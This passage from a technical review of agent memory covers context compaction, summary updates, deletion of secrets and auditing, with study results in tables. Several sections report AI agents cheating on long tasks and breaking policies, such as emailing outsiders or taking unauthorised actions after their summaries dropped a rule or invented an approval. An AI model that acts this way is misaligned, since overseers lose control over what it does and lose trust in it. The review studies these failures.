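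Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found similar behaviour in a test of seven models. Each session included a policy, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the policy with the full history in view, but after compaction the models broke it 30% of the time. To isolate the cause, Chen gave one model, GLM-5.1, a summary without the policy, and it broke the policy in 60% of cases. When Chen restored the policy to the same summary, the rate was 0%.

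Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific policies but by only 6 for general safety rules, such as not destroying a live database, because models often refuse such requests without being told to. The choice of summariser affected violations more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke the company policies 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% with a DeepSeek model's. Chen used very short summaries and always included a prohibited request, so violations are probably rarer in ordinary work.

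The evidence from longer tasks is weaker. Salle and colleagues looked for cheating in their program-rebuilding runs. They write that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't have started it. Their detailed results support this only for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Began before first compaction | Began later, rule still in summary | Began later, rule missing | Unclear |
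|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The two GPT models usually started cheating after a summary had dropped the rule they broke. But their summaries dropped most of the rules nearly every time, so the timing alone doesn't show that the loss caused the cheating. In runs that had been honest up to the first compaction, agents broke 0.6% of the rules missing from a summary before the next summary was written, compared with 0.3% of the rules still present. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 29% of the dropped constraints that became relevant again and 19% of the preserved ones. Agents broke dropped rules more often in both comparisons, but either difference could be due to chance.

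Summaries can also add rules or permissions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested two small open models and found invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries and false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. In one case, a colleague approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary still listed the change as approved. Replacing false permissions with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Removing invented restrictions had a less consistent effect. False permissions are rare, but one could be more dangerous than a missing rule. If a summary wrongly recorded that Dana had approved the deletions, the agent would have no reason to ask her.

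### A separate list of instructions

Wang and colleagues got much better results by no longer relying on the summariser to preserve standing instructions. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for instructions meant to last beyond the current task and adds any it finds to a list. At compaction, the system attaches the whole list to the end of the summary, so no later summary can reword or drop the instructions.

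The lists contained 94% of the planted instructions for tool use, 95% for web research and 90% for chat. Compliance rose from about 54% with the summaries alone to between 93% and 96% with the lists added. Asking the summariser to preserve standing instructions helped much less. In the chat test, it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

The extra work takes at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. But the planted instructions in the main tests began "For the rest of this session", which makes them easier to recognise than a casual request to check first. The extractor also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule that the agent found in a file. It only adds to the list, so if Dana handed the job of approving deletions to Omar, the list could contain both the old rule and the new one.

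### Scores on long tasks

Losing rules doesn't necessarily lower an agent's scores. Salle and colleagues had agents reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild programs and train small language models, in tasks that could last up to ten hours. They triggered compaction at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 compacted its history an average of about 15 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. At the highest, GPT-5.4 averaged about two compactions and Claude Opus 4.6 about 0.7.

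The scores of these two models, which have context windows of about a million tokens, did not change measurably. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, was worse at reproducing papers when compaction happened early. It scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more. Its scores for rebuilding programs stayed roughly the same. The study could have missed a modest effect. It used only three papers and two programs and ran each task twice per setting, and its results for training models varied too much to support a conclusion.

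The researchers also tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction and giving its location in the summary. This didn't raise scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. If an agent can already work out its progress from the project's files, another copy of the conversation may add little. The full history could still be useful for things these scores don't measure, such as checking a rule.

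When a cheaper summariser, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's score did not change measurably.

Ordinary scores can also hide broken rules. The researchers recalculated the results for tasks that involved rebuilding programs or training models, giving zero to every run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores had stayed about the same regardless of how often an agent compacted. The new scores fell from 0.03 below the task average with no compactions to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. Longer runs have more compactions and also more time for cheating, so this doesn't prove that compaction caused the drop.

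### When the agent can't fall back on its files

Salle and colleagues call these benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal is fixed and the agent's progress is saved on disk. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the saved files matter. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted each a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and had 12 recent models summarise the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary. It still had the exact original instructions but could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed.

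It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. The averages were about 74% for coding and 43% for web research, where most of the evidence exists only in the conversation. Later interruptions hurt research, lowering success from 52.9% to 34.6%, but coding improved. For coding, Chen and colleagues also tried restarting the agent without its history:

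| Point of interruption | Original files, no summary | Saved files, no summary | Saved files and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

At the last interruption, the saved files alone raised success by 56 percentage points, which strongly supports the explanation that files protect an agent's progress. The summary added another 14 points, so files don't replace it. It still has to record things like rejected ideas and unfinished plans.

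The losses are larger than Salle and colleagues found, partly because the test is stricter. An agent that had to look something up again could run out of actions, whereas in ordinary work it would take longer. The researchers had also selected tasks with a perfect record, so some would have failed on another attempt even without compaction.

In failed runs, the agent tended to repeat work when its summaries omitted something important. Summaries that presented a guess as fact were more common when the agent stopped too early, with a wrong or incomplete result. A guess presented as fact may be harder for the agent to correct than an omission, because nothing prompts the agent to check it.

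The choice of summariser may affect coding results too. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, kept the same coding agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved between 49.0% and 55.5% of software problems, depending on the summariser. The gap is 13 problems in a sample of 200, so some of it could be chance.

An agent's work can suffer even when it can retrieve everything again. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, the agent can query an app again for anything missing from its summary. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that success rates still fell as the context window shrank, more sharply on longer tasks. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that smaller windows reduced agents' reliability more than their ability to solve a task at all.

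In *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) analysed 590 compactions in AppWorld. After each one, they reran the agent three to five times each with the earlier context and with the new summary. In 344 cases, the agent made more failed or repeated calls in its next three actions when it had the summary. The average increase was about one extra call for every three compactions. With so few reruns, some of the 344 cases would occur by chance. The agent's window was also only 4,096 tokens. An agent with a much larger window would compact far less often, so the effect would probably be small in most sessions.

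## Why is a summary hard to update when a fact changes?

A summary is hard to update because its facts aren't stored separately. To change one fact, a model has to find every sentence that states or depends on the old value and rewrite the text, which could change or drop other facts. Storing each fact as its own record mostly removes that risk, but systems that do this still miss many changes, return old values alongside new ones, and keep conclusions that no longer follow.

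### Changing the retry limit

Suppose the agent's memory correctly holds all eight facts about Dana's project, and on 8 March Dana lowers the retry limit from 7 to 5. A system with separate records, such as Mem0, can simply overwrite the old value. It can also keep the old record and give it an end date:

| Fact | Value | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry limit | 7 | 1 March | 8 March |
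| Retry limit | 5 | 8 March | – |

With these dates, the agent can apply the new limit and still explain why an import on 4 March had seven retries. An old value isn't an error in an answer about the past, and *PACMI* (2026), a study of outdated memories, instructs its judge not to penalise it there.

Now suppose the memory is a summary that includes these two sentences:

"The import program retries a failed import up to 7 times, once every ten minutes. If an import is still failing after an hour and ten minutes, the agent should tell Omar."

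The second sentence depends on the first because seven retries take 70 minutes. With five retries, the agent should tell Omar after 50 minutes. Searching the summary for "7" or "retries" won't find the second sentence, and Dana's message doesn't mention Omar, so the model has to infer the connection.

If the model rewrites the whole summary, the other seven facts could change too. Even if each had a 98% chance of staying the same, all seven would stay the same only 87% of the time. Replacing just the two affected sentences would avoid this, if the model finds both.

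Most of the ways an update can fail also occur with separate records:

| Failure | What the memory contains afterwards | Does it happen with separate records? |
|---|---|---|
| The memory had already lost the old value | Only the new limit, or nothing about retries | Yes, if the system never stored the fact |
| The memory had generalised the value | "Retries are limited" | Yes, if the record was vague |
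| Both values remain, without dates | "Up to 7 times" and "up to 5 times" | Yes, if the system adds a record without closing the old one |
| A conclusion from the old value remains | The new limit, but the old waiting time for Omar | Yes |
| The update damages another fact | The new limit, but no approval rule | Only if the system also edits other records |

In the first case, the agent can't tell that anything has changed, so it has no reason to recheck settings it chose under the old limit. In the second, "Retries are limited" is true whether the limit is 5 or 7, so a model that looks for contradictions would leave the sentence as it is.

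### Updating a set of notes

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a set of knowledge-update questions. A user mentions a fact in one conversation and a changed version in a later one, often in passing, and the agent has to give the current version. An answer that gives the current version can still count as correct if it also mentions the old one.

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) used the 78 knowledge-update questions to test something close to a rolling summary. The agent read one conversation at a time, rewrote its notes after each, and never saw the earlier conversations again. The notes were limited to 300 characters, slightly more than the length of the original summary of Dana's project. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly with the full conversations in view and 77% with only its notes. For GPT-4.1, accuracy fell from 91% to 64%.

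Both of the wrong answers Patel quotes involve facts missing from the notes. When asked where Rachel had moved, for example, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about Rachel. The experiment didn't include facts that stayed the same, so it can't show how much of the drop came from updating and how much from the tiny space allowed for notes.

Allowing longer notes didn't help in a follow-up with GPT-4.1-mini. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two conversations to 48, and it stayed at 28% when the notes could be up to about 7,150 characters long. But this test had only 25 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

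Separate records can also lose information during an update. When Wu and colleagues tried ChatGPT in August 2024, it kept a list of facts about the user and tended to overwrite crucial ones as the chat continued.

### Do failed updates start with missing facts?

Most memory tests grade only the final answer, so an error could come from any earlier step. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, tested the steps separately. They simulated long conversations between an assistant and 20 users, with a list of 14,948 facts that a memory system should store, including 3,122 updates. GPT-4o graded three tasks:

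1. **Extraction:** The system reads a conversation, and GPT-4o checks which of the listed facts it stored.
2. **Updating:** The researchers retrieve the ten most relevant records for each update. To count as correct, the records must contain every detail of the new version, and the old version must be gone or marked as outdated.
3. **Question answering:** The system retrieves 20 records for each of 3,467 questions, and GPT-4o answers from them.

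The medium histories average about 160,000 tokens per user. The long ones add irrelevant exchanges to reach about a million. All the systems in the table store separate records. The scores are percentages, and Zep has no extraction score because it offered no way to list everything it had stored from a conversation.

| System | Facts stored, medium | Updates correct, medium | Updates omitted, medium | Answers correct, medium | Facts stored, long | Updates correct, long | Answers correct, long |
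|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 81.9 | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| Zep | – | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | – | 37.4 | 50.2 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 28.1 |
| Mem0, graph version | 43.3 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 32.4 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 17.0 | 53.8 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 33.6 |

Nearly all the failed updates were omissions, and no system got more than 1.2% of updates factually wrong. Chen and colleagues caution that this low rate doesn't mean the systems are accurate, because few updates reached the stage where a factual error could occur.

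They attribute the omissions mainly to extraction, since a system can't update a fact it never stored. Mem0's results fit this explanation, because it stored far fewer facts on the long histories and also made far fewer correct updates. Supermemory's results fit less well, because it stored more facts on the long histories but its number of correct updates barely rose.

The published results don't track individual updates across the three tasks, so they can't show what share of failures began with a missing fact. An update also counts as omitted if the system stored the new version but the search didn't find it. Some of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, the system with the best scores.

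In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), also from MemTensor, report much better results on the medium histories. They trained a small model to decide whether to store a statement, look up related memories first, wait for more information, or ignore it. The model stored 96.6% of the listed facts and made 94.55% of the updates correctly, twice Zep's 47.28% in the same table. But the comparison isn't like for like, because GPT-4.1-mini judged MemReader, while the figures for Zep and the other older systems match those in *HaluMem*, where GPT-4o was the judge.

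Better updates also didn't lead to better answers. MemReader answered 57.0% of the questions correctly, about the same as Zep and ten points below MemOS. It used a different model to write the answers, which could explain some of the gap, but the pattern also appears among MemReader's own versions. The smallest version made 82.7% of updates correctly, and it answered more questions correctly (59.5%) than the version with the best updates.

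One possible reason is that MemReader stores too much. *HaluMem* includes false statements that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. By *HaluMem*'s definition of the score, MemReader ignored only 19% of these statements and Mem0 ignored 57%. However, Kang and colleagues' table marks lower scores as better on this measure, while higher scores are better in *HaluMem*.

Scores also vary between tests. Memobase made only 5.2% of *HaluMem*'s updates correctly, but Kang and colleagues list it at 89.7% on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, compared with 91.0% for MemReader and 74.4% for Zep. LongMemEval grades one final answer per history, while *HaluMem* checks every detail of every update. Chen and colleagues also limited Memobase to 250 tokens of retrieved text in the updating task because its search can't return a set number of records. That limit may have hidden updates that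 Memobase had stored.

### Old and new values together

If a memory contains both retry limits, a question about the current limit matches both equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that had changed, such as athletes' teams and politicians' offices. In 53% of cases, an ordinary similarity search returned an outdated version first.

Murshed then compared two memories that always returned the same statement first, which was nearly always the current one. One had overwritten the old versions, while the other kept them, so they appeared further down the results. A language model answered each question from the top five results, with or without the year of each statement:

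| Memory | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | GLM-4.6, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps old versions | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| Overwrites old versions | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% |

Old values did a lot of harm when they were undated but almost none when they were dated. Accurate dates therefore work nearly as well as overwriting, and they preserve the history. The statements were simple, with one fact each, so dates may help less with messier text. A summary can include dates too, as in "The limit has been 5 since 8 March (previously 7)", but every later rewrite has to keep them.

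Showing the order of statements doesn't always stop a model from using an outdated one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small Qwen models numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when given the current statement and three unrelated ones. When the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated value.

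Many of the new facts in this test contradicted common knowledge. In one, Thomas Kyd replaces Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The drop could therefore be smaller for private facts.

An explicit label such as "outdated" may help when a fact changes. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that removing one such label lowered accuracy by up to 14 points. It warns that these labels make tests too easy, but the same clue would be useful in a real memory.

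The system also has to use the labels it stores. Graphiti, the software at the core of Zep, labelled 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid in Murshed's test, but its default search did not use those labels. Putting valid facts first raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%.

Before a system can overwrite or close a record, it must recognise that a new statement is about the same fact as the record. This is harder when people use short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". In a memory that overwrote the most similar record, the share of searches that ranked the current value first dropped from 85.9% to 51.3% when later statements used short names. Dana's message might say only "five tries is enough", without mentioning imports.

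Letting a model edit several records at once again puts other facts at risk. Murshed tested ERASE, a method in which a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new statement and can keep, rewrite or delete them. When Qwen2.5-14B was the editor, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement hadn't mentioned. For 13% of the facts tested, no version remained in the search results. GLM-4.6 did much better as the editor, and 98% of the answers from its memory were correct.

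### Conclusions that outlive their facts

The instruction to tell Omar after 70 minutes is an example of what *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls a propagated conflict, where a change in one fact makes another out of date without anyone saying so. In the paper's example, a user cycles to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. An assistant that remembers both facts should stop suggesting the bicycle.

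Models have trouble with this even when they can see the whole history. For propagated conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, recognised that the old fact no longer held 69% of the time when asked directly. On ordinary requests, such as one for a commuting plan, it took the change into account 55% of the time. When the request assumed the old fact, for instance by asking for a maintenance plan because the user cycles daily, it did so 14% of the time.

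Separate records didn't solve the problem. Across all types of conflict and question, Zep scored 6.0% and Mem0 8.3%. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model that scored only 8.7% when given the history itself, so newer versions may do better. In another system, LightMem, updates failed mainly because it didn't recognise that old entries needed changing. When new evidence arrived, LightMem found the old entry 60.5% of the time, but it judged that only 3.3% of those entries needed an update.

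Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks related parts of the memory whenever something changes, so an injury would prompt a check of travel habits. It scored 68.0% overall with the same older model. For Dana's project, a check like this would have to connect the retry limit with the instruction about Omar.

A summary may have an advantage here, because the model sees the facts together and can correct the waiting time when it changes the limit. ChatGPT used to save separate facts as bullet points but now keeps a prose profile and updates it in the background, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents the company's new memory system partly as a way to deal with stale information.

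Patel cites OpenAI's own figure of 75.1% success at updating outdated context, up from 9.4% in 2024. OpenAI hasn't released the test, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the prose format rather than better models.

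## Can a fact be withdrawn or deleted after it has been summarised?

A system can withdraw or delete a fact after summarising it if it has a record of everything written from that fact. A prose summary contains no such record, so the safest remedy is to write a new summary from the remaining original messages, which is possible only if the system has kept them. Even a new summary may not erase a private fact, because the remaining messages can reveal it.

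Withdrawing a fact means the agent stops relying on it because it turned out to be false. Suppose Omar told the team that the hosting contract doesn't cover MongoDB, then realised he had read an old contract. The agent should drop this claim and any conclusions based on it, but it can keep a note that Omar once said so.

Erasing a fact means making it unrecoverable, usually because it is private. The fact may be true, and conclusions drawn from it can stay if they don't reveal it. If Dana mentioned a colleague's illness to explain why the move is on 14 March and later asked the agent to forget it, the date could stay, but every mention of the illness would have to be removed from all summaries and backups. Withdrawing or erasing a fact differs from replacing a value because there is no new value to store.

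*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes deletion from forgetting, where a system still stores a memory but is less likely to retrieve it. It warns that a claim in a user's profile can stay active after the conversation that supported it is gone.

### Beliefs stored with their reasons

Truth maintenance systems are programs that keep track of why they believe things. Jon Doyle described one in 1979, and Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, explains how it works. Each belief has one or more stored reasons. The program keeps a belief as long as at least one independent reason for it remains, and drops it when the last one goes. Here is how the MongoDB decision might look:

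| Belief | Stored reasons |
|---|---|
| A. The hosting contract does not cover MongoDB. | Omar said so. |
| B. The team can't use MongoDB. | A |
| C. Nobody needs MongoDB training. | B |
| D. The new system should use PostgreSQL. | B; also, the team already knows PostgreSQL. |

When Omar takes back his statement, A loses its only reason and is withdrawn, followed by B and then C. D stays because it has a second reason. Circular support doesn't count, so D would also be withdrawn if its second reason were that the import program is built for PostgreSQL and D were the only reason for building it that way.

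A reason can also require that the program does not hold a certain belief, which is useful for assumptions. For example, the agent might assume Omar is available to answer questions unless it believes he is on leave.

A prose summary contains none of this structure. The summary of Dana's project records that she vetoed MongoDB but not why, so an agent that learned about Omar's mistake would have no sign that the veto was worth reconsidering. Adding "because the hosting contract does not cover it" would help, but the agent still couldn't tell whether Dana had other reasons.

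Some philosophers doubt that keeping track of the reasons for beliefs is worthwhile. Gilbert Harman pointed to experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed something and often went on believing it after the evidence for it was discredited. He also argued that it is reasonable to keep a belief until there is a specific reason to doubt it. Peter Gärdenfors thought that tracking reasons takes far more effort than it is worth, since people seldom have to withdraw a reason.

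Doyle replies that a useful program doesn't have to think like a person, and that Harman's principle can itself be stored as a reason for a belief, namely that nobody has challenged it. When no reason depends on the absence of a belief, the time an update takes grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, and usually much more slowly. Gärdenfors preferred to rank beliefs by how reluctantly one would give them up, but maintaining a ranking that captured the same information as the stored reasons would probably take at least as much computation.

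This is a good answer about computing time, but it assumes that the program receives the reasons. In Doyle's design, a larger reasoning program supplies them. People in a conversation leave most of their reasons unstated, and a language model that summarises the conversation doesn't list which messages led to each sentence.

### Working out the reasons afterwards

Several recent systems try to recover the missing reasons. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which is meant to catch conclusions that remain after the facts behind them have changed, like the 70-minute wait before telling Omar once the retry limit has changed. It looks for pairs of beliefs that may be connected, using clues such as a shared task or the word "because". For each pair, a language model judges whether the second belief would still hold if the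 first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. If the first belief later becomes invalid, StateGraph drops the second only if it depended strictly on the first and has no other support. If the dependence was weak, it marks the second belief as uncertain.

Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 cases they wrote themselves, comparing it with their own reimplementation of the prototype that Chao and colleagues built to check related memories. StateGraph was better at identifying which other beliefs and plans needed revision. Its F1 score was 6.9 points higher when the consequence was one step away and 26.0 points higher when it was at least three steps away. It also used about 12,500 tokens per case, compared with 90,600 for the reimplementation. The growing lead is consistent with explicit links helping on long chains, but these 50 cases can't show how well the method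 works on real conversations.

*TRACE* (2026) similarly uses one model step to identify statements that may be outdated and another to check them, but acknowledges that this may miss hidden dependencies. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) instead records the links between messages, tool calls and memories while the agent works, then uses them to repair whatever a faulty memory affected. This requires the agent's software to log all of these from the start, so the method can't repair a summary made without those logs.

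### Deleting only the original message

A false belief that remains after it has been withdrawn may do no harm if it never comes up again. Erasure must meet a stricter standard, because one remaining copy is enough to reveal a secret.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random codes in long chat histories, stored the histories in different ways, and tested whether questioning the agent could recover the codes. Gemma 3 12B revealed 73% of the codes when its memory held the original messages and 29% when it held a summary of key facts. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 70% to 28%. Summarising therefore reduced the number of codes recovered by about 60%, while the share of correct answers about the user fell by about five percentage points, or by at most two for Gemma on a stricter measure.

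So omission, though usually a fault in an agent's work, can protect privacy. But a random code is the kind of detail that a summariser tends to drop. In the same experiment, Gemma's recall of exact strings fell after summarising, while its recall of facts that can be paraphrased hardly changed, so a summary would probably protect a door code better than a diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues then deleted the codes from 50 of the histories. When they removed only the original text, the summaries still revealed the code in about 20% of cases. For Gemma the rate was 21%, the same as with no deletion. Three other methods reduced the rate to zero: writing new summaries from the cleaned messages, removing the code from the summaries as well, and replacing the code in the summaries with a redaction mark.

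The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers knew the exact string to remove and then tested for the same string. A summary could describe a colleague's illness as "staffing problems in March", which a search for the original words wouldn't find. The experiment does show that a deletion has to reach the summaries, and that several simple methods work once it does.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret, built a summary, and then deleted the original message. A matched control agent went through the same steps without ever receiving the secret. When asked one direct question, the agents that had received the secret revealed it in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 cases with unfamiliar kinds of secret. The control agents never produced it, so guessing can't explain the result.

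These rates don't measure how often a real summary would retain a secret, because the "summary" in this test was the original records joined word for word. A more informative experiment removed every complete copy of the secret but left its three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the whole secret in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, they never reconstructed the secret, but they still revealed the other two parts in most cases.

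Saleh and colleagues also found that a deletion test can wrongly indicate success. Two of the models scored zero under one set of instructions because the scoring program looked for the secret in the wrong part of the reply. About three-quarters of their replies in one group of tests contained it. An agent can also save a secret again after revealing it. In 76 cases where Qwen2.5-7B had recovered the secret, it repeated the secret in a new session 64 times when it couldn't save its answer and all 76 times when it could. Saving had no consistent effect on the other two models.

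### Facts that other messages give away

Even if no summary was ever made, a deleted secret can still be inferred from the messages that remain. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) designed 456 secrets and wrote them into 15 conversations of about 2,900 messages each. One or more messages state each secret outright, and about eight others don't mention it but together imply it. For example, a user asks the agent to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Other messages still include a contract naming the firm, a company filing naming its owner, a mention of the owner's spouse at a dinner, and a staff list giving that spouse's job.

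The researchers measured two things after each deletion. One was whether the assistant could answer a multiple-choice question about the secret using its own search. The other was whether the same model could answer when given all the surviving records connected with the secret. In a store that kept every message word for word and wrote no summaries, the results across four models were:

| Deleted from the store | Assistant answers correctly | Fact can be inferred from what remains |
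|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91–95% | At least 94% |
| Messages stating the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| Those, plus the ten closest search results | 19–23% | 59–62% |
| Those, plus ten results chosen by a model from the top twenty | 8–11% | 41–46% |

In the last row, the assistant seems to have forgotten nearly everything, but more than 40% of the secrets can still be inferred. A user who checks a deletion by asking the assistant about the secret could easily be misled.

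Deleting ten extra messages should have been enough, since deleting the right five or fewer would have made any of the secrets impossible to infer. But the twenty search results the model chose from contained only about half of the relevant messages, because a message about a dinner doesn't look much like a request to forget a contract. In a smaller test, letting the model choose its ten deletions from sixty results instead of twenty lowered the share of inferable secrets by 12 to 24 percentage points.

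Summarising was not the deciding factor. LightMem, which keeps consolidated summaries without the original text, ended up at 39–43% after the most careful deletion, about the same as the store with no summaries. MemoryBank, which keeps the original messages and adds daily summaries, ended up at 72–76%, but its search also found fewer of the relevant messages.

The inference test is demanding because it gives the model the relevant records already picked out from thousands, which a curious colleague wouldn't have. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately gave every secret a trail of evidence, and nobody knows how many real secrets have one. The percentages are therefore better read as a warning about what deletion can miss than as an estimate of a typical user's risk.

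### Deleting everything written from a message

If a system stores links between each summary and its sources, it can trace what was derived from a deleted message, remove it all, and rebuild the summaries from the messages that remain. In *AfterDeleteBench*, this reduced recovery of deleted information to zero in every setting the researchers tried. But the benchmark's links were complete by design, and Saleh and colleagues call the result an idealised upper bound.

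A real system has to decide which links between records to store. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact about the code, and a week later it uses the summary to write a profile. A broad rule links each new record to everything the model could see when writing it, so all three records can be traced back to Alice's message. A narrower rule links each record only to the few that resemble it most. This preserves more of the memory when a message is deleted, but it can miss a message that influenced one phrase of a long summary.

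Even the broad rule records only what the model read, not what it used. *MemShift* (2026) makes this point about withdrawing consent, where the system needs to know which records really depend on the user's data. The broad rule errs on the side of deleting too much. If a user deletes a random share p of all messages, and f messages lie behind a derived record, then:

Chance that the record survives ≈ (1 − p)^f

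If 1% of messages are deleted, a record based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 100 has only a 37% chance. Ameur and colleagues measured this effect with a model that summarised whole sessions and also read some of its earlier summaries. Each record was based on about 180 messages on average, and deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the records. When the same model instead extracted facts from four messages at a time, deleting 1% of the messages erased only 3.8% of the records.

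Rebuilding repaired most of the damage. With session summaries, the F1 of the agent's answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion, then returned to 27.9 once the model rewrote the summaries of the affected sessions from the surviving material. With four-message extracts, F1 fell only from 31.8 to 30.7 after the deletion.

The same rule deletes much more when the memory is a single rolling summary. The summary is built from every message so far, so deleting any one of them erases all of it. If the system has kept the other messages, it can write a new summary. If it has discarded them, the agent must either lose its entire memory or ask a model to edit the secret out, which may leave traces of it in the text.

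### Destroying the key instead of the text

Deleted text often survives in backups and in unused parts of database files. Cryptographic erasure encrypts each record and destroys the key when the record is deleted, which makes every copy unreadable at once. Giving each record an independent key isn't enough for an agent's memory, because the summary of a deleted message could still be decrypted with its own key.

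Ameur and colleagues solve this by making the keys follow the provenance links. Their system, Linera, works in four steps:

1. A master secret generates a separate key for each original message.
2. The key for a derived record is computed from the keys of all the records the model saw when writing it, plus a value of its own.
3. To forget a message, the system alters the master secret so that it can no longer generate that message's key.
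4. Nobody can then compute the key of any record derived from the message, so all of them become unreadable, including copies that the system never located.

The researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, had a 7-billion-parameter model write session summaries and facts, and then deleted the messages containing the secrets. They counted how many secrets, or at least their topics, someone could recover with access to every file and all the current keys:

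| Method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| Separate key for each record | 67 |
| One key for every five sessions | 67 |
| Linera, links to the three most similar records | 13 |
| Linera, links to everything the model saw | 0 |

Separate keys barely helped because the model had copied the exact secret into its own summaries or facts in 60 of the 71 cases. The 13 failures with narrower links exposed only the topic, not the secret, but they show how much deletion depends on complete provenance.

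In a trial with Mem0, the system that stores extracted facts, the researchers searched for the memories about three secrets and deleted them with Mem0's own command. No active memory then mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in Mem0's files, partly because it keeps a history that includes the text of deleted memories. That history would help in withdrawing a false fact, since it records what the agent's memory used to contain, but it prevents the secrets from being fully erased. Adding Linera made the secrets unrecoverable, but in a longer trial only 3 of 130 memories survived, because Mem0 gives its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts.

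Linera's mathematical proof of security applies only if the links include everything the model saw, so it wouldn't hold if a tool read the memory without going through Linera. The method can't delete copies that left the system earlier, or a second message in which Alice repeats her code. It also can't remove separate clues in other messages, because those messages weren't derived from the deleted one. When Zhang and colleagues deleted everything derived from the messages that stated a secret, 85% to 99% of the secrets could still be inferred across their five memory designs.

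## Can a summarised memory be audited?

An auditor can check a summarised memory properly only if the system has kept the original records. Without them, the auditor may still find out how the agent used a stored sentence, but usually can't tell whether the sentence was accurate or what the summary left out.

Suppose a customer import fails on 14 March after five attempts, and Dana asks why the program gave up so early. The agent had set the limit because its summary contained the sentence "The import program retries a failed import up to 5 times." An audit has to answer four questions:

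| Question | If the system kept the conversation | If the system discarded it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the sentence rest on? | Dana's message about retries | Unknown, or a link to a message that no longer exists |
| Is it accurate? | No, the message gives a limit of 7 | The memory can't settle it |
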